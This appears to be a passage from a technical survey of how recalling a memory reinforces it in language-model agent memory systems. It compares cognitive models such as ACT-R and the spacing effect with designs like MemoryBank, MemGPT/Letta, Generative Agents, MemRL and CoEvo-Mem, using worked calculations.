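The best argument for reinforcing recalled memories comes from Anderson and Schooler's *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They argue that because no large store can keep everything equally accessible, it should check memories in order of need probability, the chance that a memory is needed now. It should stop when that chance multiplied by the benefit of a successful retrieval is less than the effort of checking the next memory. A memory's past use helps estimate its need probability.

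They tested how well past use predicts need in three records of demands on people's memories: words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days, words that parents said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email from 1985 to 1989. In each record, they counted how often an item appeared over 100 days or utterances and checked whether it appeared in the next day or utterance.

The chance that an item would appear next rose almost linearly with how often it had appeared before. A word that had appeared in the headlines on 20 of the past 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. For email senders the chance was 0.9 times the past proportion, and for parents' words it was 0.76 times. On the odds scale, the rise was slightly steeper than proportional, with exponents between 1.13 and 1.28 for items that appeared fewer than 50 times. The odds that an item would appear next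 also fell as a power of the time since it last appeared, with exponents from 0.73 to 0.83. An exponential function did not fit any of the three records.

If an agent's tasks follow the same pattern, a rule in which every use adds equally to the odds that a memory will be needed is a sensible estimate, and a rule that ignores past use wastes information. The data also fit a power law better than the exponential decay in MemoryBank and FadeMem. *Recency and Context* adds that the odds depend on how closely the current context resembles those in which the memory was needed before. So even on this argument, history should only supplement relevance.

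### When the agent's own recalls count as demand

Anderson and Schooler counted events that a person's memory didn't cause. For example, editors put Qaddafi in a headline whether or not readers remember who he is. (Emails are a little less independent, because someone who remembers a colleague may write to them and get a reply.) An agent, however, usually counts its own recalls. A top-k search returns k memories even if the task needs only one, and a system that records a use for each of them treats its own choices as evidence that the task needed them all.

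A small calculation shows how much this can distort the estimate. Let u be the rate at which tasks really need a memory, and r the rate at which the system records a use. Suppose the search also returns the memory without need, at a rate of φr, because a higher recorded rate improves its rank. The recorded rate then settles at

$$r = u + \varphi r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{u}{1-\varphi}$$

With φ = 0.5 the system overestimates how often tasks need a memory by a factor of two, and with φ = 0.9 by a factor of ten. If φ were the same for every memory, the memories would still be ranked in the right order. But a vague memory, such as "prefers simple solutions", partly matches many kinds of queries and so has a high φ. If tasks need it on 10% of days and its φ is 0.7, its recorded rate is 33%. A specific memory that tasks need on 20% of days, with a φ of 0.1, has a recorded rate of 22%.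 The vague memory therefore ranks higher, although tasks need it half as often.

Missed recalls distort the record in the other direction. An email from a forgotten acquaintance still counted in Anderson and Schooler's data, but when an agent needs a memory and fails to find it, the agent usually records nothing, so the memory looks as if it wasn't needed. CAMeR avoids some of this distortion by counting matches with the user's messages whether or not the memory reaches the context window.

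Human memory has the same kind of loop. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) describe how recalling an item makes a person more likely to recall it again but may make other items linked to the same cues harder to recall. The loop's resemblance to human memory therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

### The spacing effect

People remember material better in the long run if they spread their practice out than if they do it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. The effect depends on when the test comes. In an experiment by Glenberg that Anderson and Schooler discuss, people saw each pair of items twice and took a test after a short or long delay. Recall was better after a short delay when the two presentations had been close together, and better after a long delay when they had been further apart.

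The basic activation formula can't produce the spacing effect. If a memory was used twice, most recently ten days ago, the sum is 0.62 when the uses were one day apart and 0.50 when they were 20 days apart. For a given time since the last use, wider spacing always lowers activation.

Anderson and Schooler found the spacing pattern in their three records too. Among headline words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, those with a long gap between appearances were more likely to appear again, provided the second appearance was well in the past. They suggest that a cluster of old uses often marks something that mattered only briefly, such as a news story that has since ended. Two uses far apart are better evidence of a lasting need. The same is probably true in most agents' work, where a bug can take up a whole afternoon and never matter again.

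Their remedy was to give each use its own decay rate, which is higher if the use follows soon after the one before. Pavlik and Anderson changed this rule because it looks only at the latest gap and ignores how much practice came earlier. In their version, the decay rate of use j depends on the activation B_j at the moment it occurs:

$$d_j = a + c\,e^{B_j}$$

Because e^B is the sum inside the logarithm, the decay rate rises linearly with the odds that the memory will be needed. The effect of a recall made while the memory is still strong therefore fades quickly.

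They tested this with 40 people who learned English translations of Japanese words. The participants practised each pair up to eight times, at intervals of 2, 14 or 98 trials, and returned for a second session one or seven days later. Wide spacing led to more errors in the first session but better recall in the second, and the advantage grew with the number of repetitions. With five fitted parameters, the model's typical error was 4.6 percentage points over 162 average scores. It did not reproduce the unusually large benefit for words practised eight times at intervals of 14 trials. Pavlik and Anderson (2005), in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, later compared the model with a rival and stated that it implies limited long-term benefit from further practice at high activation.

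The effect on a burst of recalls is large. The next table shows the sum 30 days after the last of ten recalls, as a multiple of the sum 30 days after a single recall. The calculation uses the values fitted to the vocabulary experiment (a = 0.167, c = 0.232), with time in seconds, and omits the adjustment for slower forgetting between sessions.

| Ten recalls | Fixed decay, d = 0.5 | Decay that depends on activation |
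|---|---|---|
| One minute apart | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| One day apart | 9.3 | 3.8 |

With fixed decay, ten recalls in nine minutes add ten times as much to the sum as one recall, even a month later. With activation-dependent decay, they add only 40% more than one recall by then. The burst still has an effect during the conversation, since a minute after the tenth recall the sum is 2.7 times what it would be after a single recall. This suits an agent well because a memory stays easy to reach while its topic is current and then loses most of the advantage.

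### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork reached a similar conclusion with their New Theory of Disuse, which the Bjork Lab dates to 1992. The theory distinguishes storage strength, how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, how easily it comes to mind now. A childhood address can have high storage strength and low retrieval strength, while a fact crammed an hour ago can have the reverse. The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Strength Vs. Storage Strength* explains that study adds most to storage strength when retrieval strength is low, so rereading a fact right after reading it adds little.

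MemoryBank already has a quantity of each kind, since S resembles storage strength and retention R resembles retrieval strength. But it adds 1 to S at every recall, whatever R is. A designer could follow the Bjorks' idea by adding 1 − R instead:

$$S \leftarrow S + (1-R), \qquad R = e^{-t/S}$$

Under MemoryBank's own rule, twenty messages about a break-up in one evening keep a memory for 48 days. If the messages come a minute apart, starting a day after the memory's last use, the first recall adds 0.63 to its strength under the changed rule, and the other nineteen together add less than 0.01. The strength ends at 1.64, which keeps the memory for just under four days at the same deletion threshold of 0.1. A memory recalled in five conversations two days apart reaches a strength of 4.0 and lasts nine days. The changed rule therefore keeps the memory recalled on five separate days longer than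 the one recalled twenty times in an evening, whereas MemoryBank's fixed increment does the reverse.

Neither approach checks whether a recall was needed. Five mistaken recalls on five different days strengthen a memory just as much as five useful ones. A vague memory that is recalled every few days would keep gaining strength, though by less each time.

### Agents that borrow from these models

In *Human-Like Remembering and Forgetting in LLM Agents*, Honda, Fujita and colleagues (2025) propose an ACT-R-inspired memory architecture for language-model agents. In *Personalized Interactions With a Social Robot*, Sievers and Russwinkel connect a language model to an ACT-R model, which stores a humanoid robot's experiences with people and retrieves them as associated recollections.

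A system can borrow from ACT-R without making recall affect later recall. Some systems use only spreading activation, the part of ACT-R's activation equation that accounts for current cues, in which activity passes along the links of a network. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes one such system, SYNAPSE, which starts from memories that match the query and runs a fixed number of steps through the network. In such a search, recalling a memory doesn't make it easier to recall later unless recall also changes the links or the starting scores.

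Hou, Tamoto and Miyashita (2024), in *My agent understands me better*, built spacing directly into a chatbot's memory. They score each memory by

$$p = \frac{1-\exp\left(-r\,e^{-t/g_n}\right)}{1-e^{-1}}$$

where r is the cosine similarity to the user's message, t is the time since the last recall, and g_n sets how slowly the memory fades after n recalls. It starts at 1 and grows with each recall by

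$$g_n - g_{n-1} = \frac{1-e^{-t}}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The increment is 0.05 after a gap of 0.1 time units, 0.46 after one unit and 0.99 after five. After a long gap, the increment is almost the same as in MemoryBank, but when recalls follow each other quickly, it is close to zero. The increment depends only on the latest gap, so it has the weakness that Pavlik and Anderson saw in the earlier lag rule.

The chatbot recalls a memory when p exceeds 0.86, a threshold that Hou and colleagues chose by trial. This threshold limits the feedback more than the spacing rule does. However often the chatbot has recalled a memory, p can't exceed its value at t = 0, which is above 0.86 only if the similarity is above 0.784. So past recalls can delay fading but can't make up for a poor match. The threshold also undermines the design's stated aim that no memory is ever completely forgotten. Once t exceeds 0.24 ×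 g, even a perfect match scores below 0.86, so no message could trigger the memory again.

How long that takes is unclear, because Hou and colleagues give no unit for t. Several scores in their table fit the formula only if one unit of t is about ten million seconds, or nearly four months. But some memories in the same table have a g above 5 after gaps of a few days, which suggests a much shorter unit for the increments to g.

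Hou and colleagues compared their score with that of Generative Agents on ten tasks drawn from conversations with their own system. Each task had four candidate events, one of which counted as correct. Their score had a significantly lower error, with a 95% interval for the mean difference of −0.27 to −0.12. Ten tasks are few, and the two scores differ in almost every part, so we can't tell from this result whether the spacing rule helped. Testing that would require a version with a fixed increment and everything else unchanged. Six people also talked with the chatbot for between a week and three months, but Hou and colleagues report only two sample exchanges.

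In one of the ten tasks, both scores ranked the wrong event first. The user mentioned a concert next Thursday, and the correct memory was that the user usually stays at home on Thursdays. The new score ranked a memory about going to the university higher. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the university memory's high relevance and long recall intervals, but from their figures, relevance alone seems to have been decisive. The home memory had a higher g (5.23 against 5.10) but a lower similarity (0.745 against 0.776). Even with no fading, it would have scored 0.831, below the university memory's 0.850. Both of these scores are below the published threshold of 0.86. A memory about ice cream scored only 0.772, yet the chatbot recalled it in one of the sample exchanges, so the threshold can't have applied to every recall.

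Hou and colleagues list difficulty with changes in a user's life as a major limitation. If someone starts a new job, memories of the old routine may have a g of 5 while memories of the new one start at 1, so the old memories fade at a fifth of the speed. Spacing makes this worse in one respect, because frequent recalls in the first week of the new routine can't raise the g of its memories to match the old ones.

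## Paging and writing back: MemGPT, Letta and reflections

ACT-R and the chatbot of Hou and colleagues keep a history for each memory and update it with every recall. MemGPT keeps no such history, but recalling a memory can still make it easier to reach later, because the agent may copy the recalled text to a place where it will see that text again.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows paging from operating systems, which make a computer's working memory seem larger than it is by moving pages of data between it and a disk. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to the working memory and two databases to the disk. The language model moves text between them by calling functions, and it decides when to search and what to save.

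### The parts of MemGPT

Packer and colleagues call everything in the context window the main context. It has three sections: system instructions, working context and a first-in-first-out queue of messages. The first entry in the queue is a running summary.

| Part | When the model sees it | What it holds | How text gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Always | Explanations of the memory system and its functions | The developer writes them |
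| Working context | Always | Key facts about the user and the agent's persona | The model calls a function |
| Running summary | Always | A summary of messages that have left the queue | The software renews it at each eviction |
| Message queue | Until eviction | Recent messages, warnings, function calls and their results | Every new message joins at the back |
| Recall storage | After a search | The full history of messages | The software saves messages automatically |
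| Archival storage | After a search | Texts of any length | The model or the developer stores them |

"Recall storage" is just MemGPT's name for its message database. Recall in the usual sense can draw on either database.

The context window fills as the queue grows. At a warning level, for example 70% of the window, the software adds a message about "memory pressure", which gives the model a chance to save anything important to working context or archival storage. At a second level, for example 100%, the software evicts about half a window's worth of messages and generates a new recursive summary from the old summary and the evicted messages. The evicted messages stay in recall storage indefinitely.

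### One archived note, from search to eviction

Suppose the archive contains the note "The user's father can't manage stairs". The agent runs on the version of GPT-4 that Packer and colleagues used, which had a window of 8,192 tokens. The user asks for a hotel for a trip with his father.

1. The model calls the archival search function with a query such as "father, travel needs".
2. The software ranks the archived texts by their cosine similarity to the query and returns the first page of results.
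3. The results join the back of the queue. The note itself stays in the archive, so the queue now holds a copy.
4. The model reads the copy, books a ground-floor room and explains the choice to the user.
5. The conversation moves on to other things. At about 5,700 tokens the software issues its warning, and the model may or may not save something.
6. At 8,192 tokens the software evicts the oldest 4,096 or so. If the copy is not among them, it goes at the next eviction.

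Packer and colleagues estimate a window's capacity by assuming 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 50 tokens per message. By that estimate, the queue holds about 144 messages and an eviction removes about 82. The copy stays for between 60 and 140 messages, depending on how full the queue was when the copy arrived. With a window of 128,000 tokens, it would stay for roughly 1,260 to 2,540 messages.

None of this changes the archived note. Packer and colleagues describe no counter, last-access time or strength for archived texts, and one wouldn't affect a ranking by cosine similarity, which depends only on the query and the text. If the agent repeats the query a year later, the note gets the same score whether the agent has recalled it a hundred times or never. Recall doesn't make the note last longer either, because nothing deletes archived texts automatically. In the terms used for the other designs,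 the note's recall gain is zero for both ranking and deletion, and the published design has no explicit reinforcement term.

Even without a fixed top-k limit, a text is less likely to reach the model when other texts push it down the search results. The model can request further pages of results, so in theory it can reach any text in the archive. But in a test with Wikipedia articles, the right article often ranked below the first dozen results, and MemGPT often stopped requesting pages too soon.

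### The same check on Letta

MemGPT has since grown into Letta, a platform for building agents with lasting memory, made by a company of the same name. According to Letta's *Searching & Querying*, archival search merges a similarity ranking with a keyword ranking and returns each result with its text, tags, creation time and relevance scores. Letta's *Search Archival Memory* also describes filters for tags and creation dates. Neither source mentions a memory's past use.

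The AI agent co-3 gives a more explicit account in *Memory Decay in Agent Systems*, written as a reference for answering users who ask whether Letta's memories can fade. co-3 says archival memory has no built-in decay, expiry date or importance score, so a six-month-old text is ranked the same way as yesterday's. The report mentions a last-access time and an access count only as proposals. It describes the ranking as pure embedding similarity, which leaves out the keyword part, but with or without keywords, earlier retrievals don't affect the ranking.

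Letta has marked the programming interface for this search as deprecated, and newer agents organise their memory differently. Letta's *MemFS* describes this memory as a set of text files under version control. Letta loads the top-level files into the system prompt on every turn. The other files are in folders, and the agent finds them by reading an index and opening those that look useful. There is no embedding search by default, so there are no search scores that past recall could raise. Version control records edits to the files but not when the agent opens them.

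### Copies that a recall can leave behind

The copy in the queue has the most immediate effect. The model reads it at every step until it is evicted, whatever the topic, because Packer and colleagues describe function results as going into the queue and the queue as part of what the model reads. A second search before the eviction would add another copy at the back, keeping the text in view for longer. This is like resetting a recency clock, except that the text stays fully visible and then disappears instead of fading. However, the visible copy makes a second search less likely, since the agent has little reason to search for something it can already see. One suggestion in *How can I recover the complete message?*, a thread on Letta's forum, is to keep important messages in view by copying them forward.

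The agent's own reply lasts longer, because MemGPT writes everything the model produces to recall storage. When the agent tells the user why it chose a ground-floor room, that explanation becomes a second searchable text about the father and stairs. The reply is in a different database from the note, and the agent searches it with a different function. It therefore doesn't take a place from other archived notes in search results, but it gives the agent another way to find the fact.

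It is less certain that the raw search result also becomes searchable. Packer and colleagues imply that it does, since they list function results among the contents of the queue and keep evicted messages in recall storage, but they don't say so directly. Letta now seems to prevent this. Letta's *Messages* lists tool results among its message types, but a review of the source code from May 2026, *Letta*, found that conversation search filters out the remains of earlier searches and tool calls. The search should still find replies to the user.

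The fact may also enter the running summary. Packer and colleagues confirm that evicted messages feed the summary, and Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes the same procedure in the later system. That any particular recalled fact survives is an inference, because it depends on what the model keeps. A fact that survives is visible on every turn until a later version of the summary omits it. If each new version had a 70% chance of keeping a given detail, about 17% of details would survive five versions.

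One experiment by Packer and colleagues shows how much detail a summary can lose. They took five-session chats between two people and asked a question that required a specific detail from an earlier session. Models without MemGPT received a summary of the earlier sessions, while those with MemGPT could search the full history. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

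| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The summary route therefore probably favours general themes over details such as a name or a date. The test can't show whether a recently recalled detail is more likely than others to enter a summary. Each chat ended with a single question, so no recall could influence a later one.

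Finally, the agent may archive the fact again. The memory-pressure warning prompts the model to save important parts of the queue, and the queue includes search results. Nothing in the published design stops the model from storing a text that came from the archive, perhaps in new words. This is also an inference, as Packer and colleagues give no example. Such duplicates would tend to accumulate in Letta, because agents can't easily change or delete archived texts, as Letta's *Archival memory* explains.

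### Promotion to an always-visible block

Recalling a fact does most to keep it available when the agent copies it into working context, which Letta implements as a set of memory blocks. Letta recommends blocks for anything that should always be visible, because archived texts can't be pinned to the context window. In the file-based version, described in Letta's *Context Repositories*, agents control what stays in view by moving files in and out of a folder called "system". The newest version uses the top level of the memory instead.

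A text in a block has a retrievability of 1, the highest possible probability, because the model sees it whatever the query is and however many other memories match better. If a search would have brought up the note about the father on 3% of turns, promoting it to a block raises that to 100%. No finite bonus in a scoring formula could guarantee this, because another memory might be more relevant by a larger margin or have a larger bonus. Promotion also takes full effect at once, whereas MemoryBank needs many recalls to make a memory safe from being forgotten.

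According to the documents, an agent can do this, but no formula determines when it does. Feedback therefore depends on whether recalling a fact makes the model more likely to promote it, and by how much. Some effect seems plausible, since a model can hardly copy a note it hasn't read, and each recall gives it another opportunity. If the model promoted a fact 2% of the times it recalled it, the fact would have an even chance of promotion after about 34 recalls. The true percentage will depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and the fact itself, so two agents with the same software and the same archive could show very different amounts of feedback.

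Letta gives each block a character limit, and an agent can insert text, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block. Once a block is full, promoting a fact into it means shortening or removing another. As with places in the top k, one fact can displace another, but here the model judges which to keep, and its choice usually lasts for many turns.

Facts stored in a block do appear in what the agent says. Packer and colleagues had MemGPT write opening messages for a new chat session and compared them with a description of the person's character and interests. With GPT-4, the openings were closer to that description than those written by people (a similarity of 0.87 against 0.80), and they tended to mention more aspects of it. They conclude that storing information in working context is key to this result. Each mention becomes a new message in recall storage and part of the material for the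 next summary. A promoted fact can therefore be copied without any further search, and an access count would not include these copies.

### Rewriting in the background

In MemGPT, the agent that talks to the user also edits the blocks. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* describes an experimental setup that splits these jobs between two agents. The main agent keeps its search functions, while a second agent runs in the background and rewrites the main agent's blocks. By default, the second agent runs after every five steps of the main agent and receives the messages since its last run. Letta advises against running it much more often, because each run uses tokens and the benefit diminishes.

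This makes promotion more regular. In a conversation of 40 steps, the background agent has eight opportunities to edit the blocks, even if the main agent never saves anything. But the background agent works mainly from recent messages. If the main agent recalls the note about the father and mentions it in a reply, the fact appears in the next batch and may enter a block. Notes that stay in the archive don't appear in any batch, so recall determines which old facts the background agent considers. Together, the two agents can produce positive feedback even though neither keeps a score.

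Once the fact is in a block, a feedback loop can form. The main agent sees the block and mentions the fact, the background agent reads the mention, and the fact seems to keep coming up. Letta's documents confirm the individual steps, but not that a background agent would treat the repeated mentions as a sign of importance, which is an inference. According to the source code review, statements in blocks also don't necessarily point back to the messages they came from. Without such a link, a background agent may struggle to distinguish a fact the user has raised five times from one the user raised once and the agent repeated four times.

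Letta now calls background review dreaming. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes subagents that go through recent conversations and update the memory files, either after a set number of steps or when the context window fills up and the software condenses it. The user can have the agent review the proposed changes before they take effect. A separate command checks the memory for duplicates, misplaced files and an overlong system prompt. For larger cleanups, a subagent merges duplicates and reorganises the memory into 15 to 25 files. Merging counteracts feedback through copies because it combines several texts about one fact back into one.

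### Reflections in Generative Agents

The characters in Generative Agents also write new records from recalled ones. In each round of reflection, the software gives the language model the 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then uses each question as a search query. The model infers general insights from the records found (five in the example prompt) and names the records that support each one. The software stores these insights in the memory stream as reflections, with pointers to the supporting records.

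In an example from Park and colleagues, the model receives records about a student, Klaus Mueller. They include an observation that he is writing a research paper and an earlier reflection that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification. From these records, the model generates a new reflection that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Later searches rank this reflection alongside the observations, and a later round of reflection can retrieve it and use it to generate a still more general one.

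When a reflection draws on a record, the record's content therefore becomes more likely to be recalled in two ways. The search resets the record's last-access time, as any search does, and the reflection repeats part of its content in a new record. The new record starts with full recency and gets its own importance score from the model. If a round produces five reflections and a character goes through two or three rounds a day, reflection adds 10 to 15 records to roughly 100 to 150 observations. If the model writes five reflections for each question, it adds 30 to 45.

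Plans extend the loop into the character's behaviour. The software stores plans in the memory stream too, and bases them partly on a summary of the character and its recent experiences. Klaus may plan to spend the morning on his paper because his memories describe him as a dedicated researcher. When he carries out the plan, he observes himself writing, and this observation can support the next reflection on his dedication. Park and colleagues describe each step, but they don't measure how far the cycle narrows a character's interests over time.

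Summarising can also help correct a bias in which many shallow records outweigh a few important ones. When a user asks Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, and he has only observations to go on, he chooses Wolfgang, the neighbour he meets most often but barely talks to. With reflections, he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research. Whether write-back distorts recall or improves it depends on what the model writes.

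Park and colleagues' comparison of versions with and without reflections measures how much reflections help in answering a question, but not how they change later searches, plans and experiences. All versions answered interview questions using memories from the same two-day simulation, which had run with the full system, but the limited versions couldn't access some kinds of record. Park and colleagues didn't run a separate simulation for each version because the simulations would have diverged, making the versions hard to compare.

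### One fact in three texts

It is easiest to see how copies affect ranking in a store where one search covers everything, as in Generative Agents. To separate this effect from recency and importance, suppose the search ranks by relevance alone and returns three texts. The store contains the note about the user's father. After recalling it for the hotel booking, the agent saves a record of the booking, and later reflects on both texts and derives a general rule from them. The user then asks for theatre tickets for an evening with his father.

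| Text | Relevance | Rank before the copies | Rank after the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's father can't manage stairs | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Outings with the father need step-free access | 0.79 | – | 2 |
| Booked a ground-floor room because the father can't manage stairs | 0.75 | – | 3 |
| The father is hard of hearing and needs to sit near the stage | 0.74 | 2 | 4 |
| The user pays at most 50 euros for a ticket | 0.72 | 3 | 5 |

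Before the copies existed, the search would have returned all three things the agent needs to know. Now it returns the same fact three times, and the agent books step-free seats at the back for 80 euros each. The two copies have displaced the memories about the father's hearing and the budget, even though no text has received a bonus and the original note's score is still 0.80. A score bonus alone can't make one fact fill several places, because a memory takes only one place however high its score.

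Copies also help the fact turn up in more searches, provided their wording differs. Suppose a text needs a relevance of 0.75 to be retrieved, and its relevance across queries follows a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. One text is then retrieved for 16% of queries. With three texts that vary independently, the chance that at least one is retrieved rises to 40%. With three identical texts, the chance stays at 16%, and they take up three places in the results each time. Real paraphrases fall between these cases, so they make the fact turn up in more searches but also take places from other memories.

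This process closely resembles an urn model. If every text had the same chance of being recalled, and each recall added one new text on the same fact, a fact's chance of another recall would be proportional to its number of texts. This is the urn model with a reinforcement exponent of 1, in which early luck sets the shares and the shares then persist. If the agent wrote a new text after only one recall in ten, the shares would take longer to settle but would be just as uneven. In practice, the same search tends to return several texts about one fact, and the agent may write only one new text about all of them. This makes growth less than proportional, so the exponent falls below 1.

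A search can limit the crowding by counting related texts as one. MemX drops near-duplicates before it returns its results, but a general rule and a hotel booking may differ too much for such a filter to catch. The pointers in Generative Agents offer a more reliable method, since they record which texts a reflection came from. A search could use them to return either the reflection or its sources, but not both. Park and colleagues describe no such rule. In the theatre example, if the booking record were also linked to the original note, this rule would limit the fact to one place in the results and make room again for the hearing problem and the budget.

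## Reinforcement that depends on whether the memory helped

MemoryBank raises a memory's strength by 1 each time it recalls the memory, whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong. Some newer designs leave a memory's standing unchanged on recall, then raise or lower it according to the outcome of the task, the user's reaction or the model's use of the text.

### MemRL: a value for each memory

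*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. It describes a system for agents that attempt many similar tasks, such as writing programs or operating a computer. The system uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) only to choose memories, so the language model's parameters stay fixed. Each memory has three parts: the intent, which is an embedding of the original request; the experience, which is a record of how the agent handled it; and the utility Q, which is an estimate of the reward the agent can expect when it uses that experience again.

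MemRL selects memories in two phases. It first collects the records whose intents are most similar to the new request, up to ten in the programming tasks, and drops any below a minimum similarity. It then ranks these candidates by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

and gives the best five to the model. The hats mean that each quantity is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a candidate lies above or below the average of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so similarity and value count equally.

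After the task, the agent receives a reward r between −1 and 1, and every memory that was in the context window gets the same update:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate α is 0.3 in all the experiments. The agent also stores a summary of the new attempt as a fresh record with a Q of 0.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1, and the agent recalls a new memory for three tasks:

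| Recall | Outcome | Calculation | Q afterwards | A plain recall count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.30 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.30) | −0.09 | 2 |
| 3 | Success | −0.09 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.09) | 0.24 | 3 |

The count rises every time, but Q moves 30% of the way toward whatever reward has just arrived. If the memory's average reward is β, the expected value of Q after n recalls is

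$$\beta\,(1 - 0.7^{\,n})$$

As recalls accumulate, the second factor approaches 1, so Q levels off at β. A memory that leads to success in 60% of tasks has an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and its expected Q after 100 recalls is 0.20. A memory that leads to success in 90% of tasks has an expected Q of 0.78 after ten recalls. A plain count of recalls would score the first memory ten times as high as the second, but MemRL ranks the second higher.

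However, only the expected value of Q settles. The last three rewards make up about two thirds of Q, so a single failure takes a memory with a perfect record from 1 to 0.4. By Zhang and colleagues' variance formula, the Q of the memory with a 60% success rate keeps fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.41. Their proof also assumes that the model and the mix of tasks stay the same and that the agent keeps using the memory indefinitely.

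### MemRL's results

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents through the same tasks ten times, using a different language model for some of the benchmarks. The table gives success rates in the last round. MemP, the strongest competing method on average, turns past attempts into reusable procedures.

| Benchmark | No memory | Similarity search | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 48.5% | 47.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
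| Lifelong Agent Bench, operating system | 67.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Lifelong Agent Bench, databases | 86.0% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 94.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 52.2% | 57.0% |

Part of MemRL's gain comes from repeating the same tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version that learned only from its earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 60.6% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on this benchmark to memorizing solutions. They also froze the trained memories and tested them on new tasks from the other four benchmarks. MemRL averaged 79.4% and similarity search 76.5%, a lead of 2.9 points, compared with roughly 8 points on repeated tasks.

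The most direct test of the value term varied λ, which sets the balance between similarity and value. Performance was best at λ = 0.5. It levelled off early with similarity alone and became erratic with value alone. Q also predicted success well. Tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time with memories in the lowest range of Q and 88.1% of the time with memories in the highest. The same pattern would appear if high-Q memories came up for easier tasks.

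In *CoEvo-Mem*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran MemRL as a baseline for their own system. MemRL scored 5.6 points higher than similarity search on operating-system tasks but 4.8 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

### User reactions and citations as rewards

A conversation rarely has a test that the agent can pass or fail. *H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025), a memory system designed for long conversations, uses the user's reaction instead. If the user approves of an answer, the system gives more weight to the memory behind it. If the user objects, it lowers that weight, and if the user doesn't react, the weight fades along a forgetting curve. Sun and Zeng give the example of a keen skier who comes to hate skiing. Under MemoryBank's rule, each mistaken suggestion of a ski trip would strengthen the outdated memory, but in H-MEM the user's objection weakens it.

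In H-MEM, a language model chooses a factor for each reaction, and the software multiplies the memory's weight by it. If approval always multiplied the weight by 1.2, two approvals would raise it from 1 to 1.44 and ten would raise it to 6.19. Sun and Zeng mention no ceiling, so H-MEM could favour a frequently approved memory over an equally good one that comes up less often. In MemRL, ten successes in a row take Q to 0.97, but further successes cannot take it above 1 because Q is a running average.

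The weight doesn't affect which memories H-MEM retrieves. H-MEM sorts memories into four levels, from broad domains down to single episodes, and searches each level by similarity. It then gives the model each memory's text along with its weight, which indicates how far to trust the memory. A weakened memory about skiing can still be among the ten retrieved. The experiments also don't test the feedback rule. H-MEM scored higher on average than five other systems on LoCoMo, but that benchmark consists of questions about finished conversations, and the ablations removed only the levels and the search through them.

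*In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the model's own citations. Its system, Reflective Memory Management, finds 20 memories by similarity, and a small trainable reranker selects five. The model writes its answer and cites the memories it used. The reward is 1 for each cited memory and −1 for each uncited one.

These rewards train the reranker, which adjusts the embeddings of queries and memories before comparing them, rather than changing a value stored for each memory. A citation therefore also raises the scores of memories that resemble the cited one, including some that the agent has never recalled. The training rule subtracts 0.5 from each reward, leaving 0.5 for a cited memory and −1.5 for an uncited one, so an uncited memory has three times as much weight in training as a cited one.

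The model cited about 20% of the memories it received at the start of training and about 40% after 1,000 steps. Even then, a system that counts recalls would also have credited the roughly 60% of recalled memories that the model did not cite.

On LongMemEval, adding this feedback to an ordinary similarity search raised the share of correct answers from 58.8% to 60.2%. The share of relevant material found in the top five results rose more, from 54.3% to 58.8%. Training the search model itself with the same rewards, without a separate reranker, cut correct answers to 31.0%. Tan and colleagues explain that retraining the whole search model takes far more data than they had.

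### CoEvo-Mem: spreading the credit

Ye and colleagues explicitly describe the feedback loop, in which retrieval determines which memories receive usage signals and the updated memories then change what the system retrieves. They aim to use this loop rather than remove it. CoEvo-Mem learns a value for each memory and trains a router that balances searching by meaning with searching by keywords.

After each task, a language model rates how much every recalled memory contributed, with a score u from 0 to 1. The memory's value then moves by a fraction of

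$$\delta = R\,u + \gamma\,\bar{Q} - Q$$

where R is the reward for the task, from 0 to 1, and Q̄ is the average value of the memories recalled together. The constant γ sets how much of that average each of them receives. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent succeeds after recalling two memories, each with a value of 0.5. If only the first contributed, its δ is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, while the other's is −0.25. The unused memory loses value even though the task succeeded, whereas MemRL would have rewarded both equally.

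CoEvo-Mem also links memories that have similar meanings or share keywords, and earlier events to later ones. Part of each δ passes along these links to memories that the search didn't return. A new memory starts with the average value of the memories the agent recalled while producing it.

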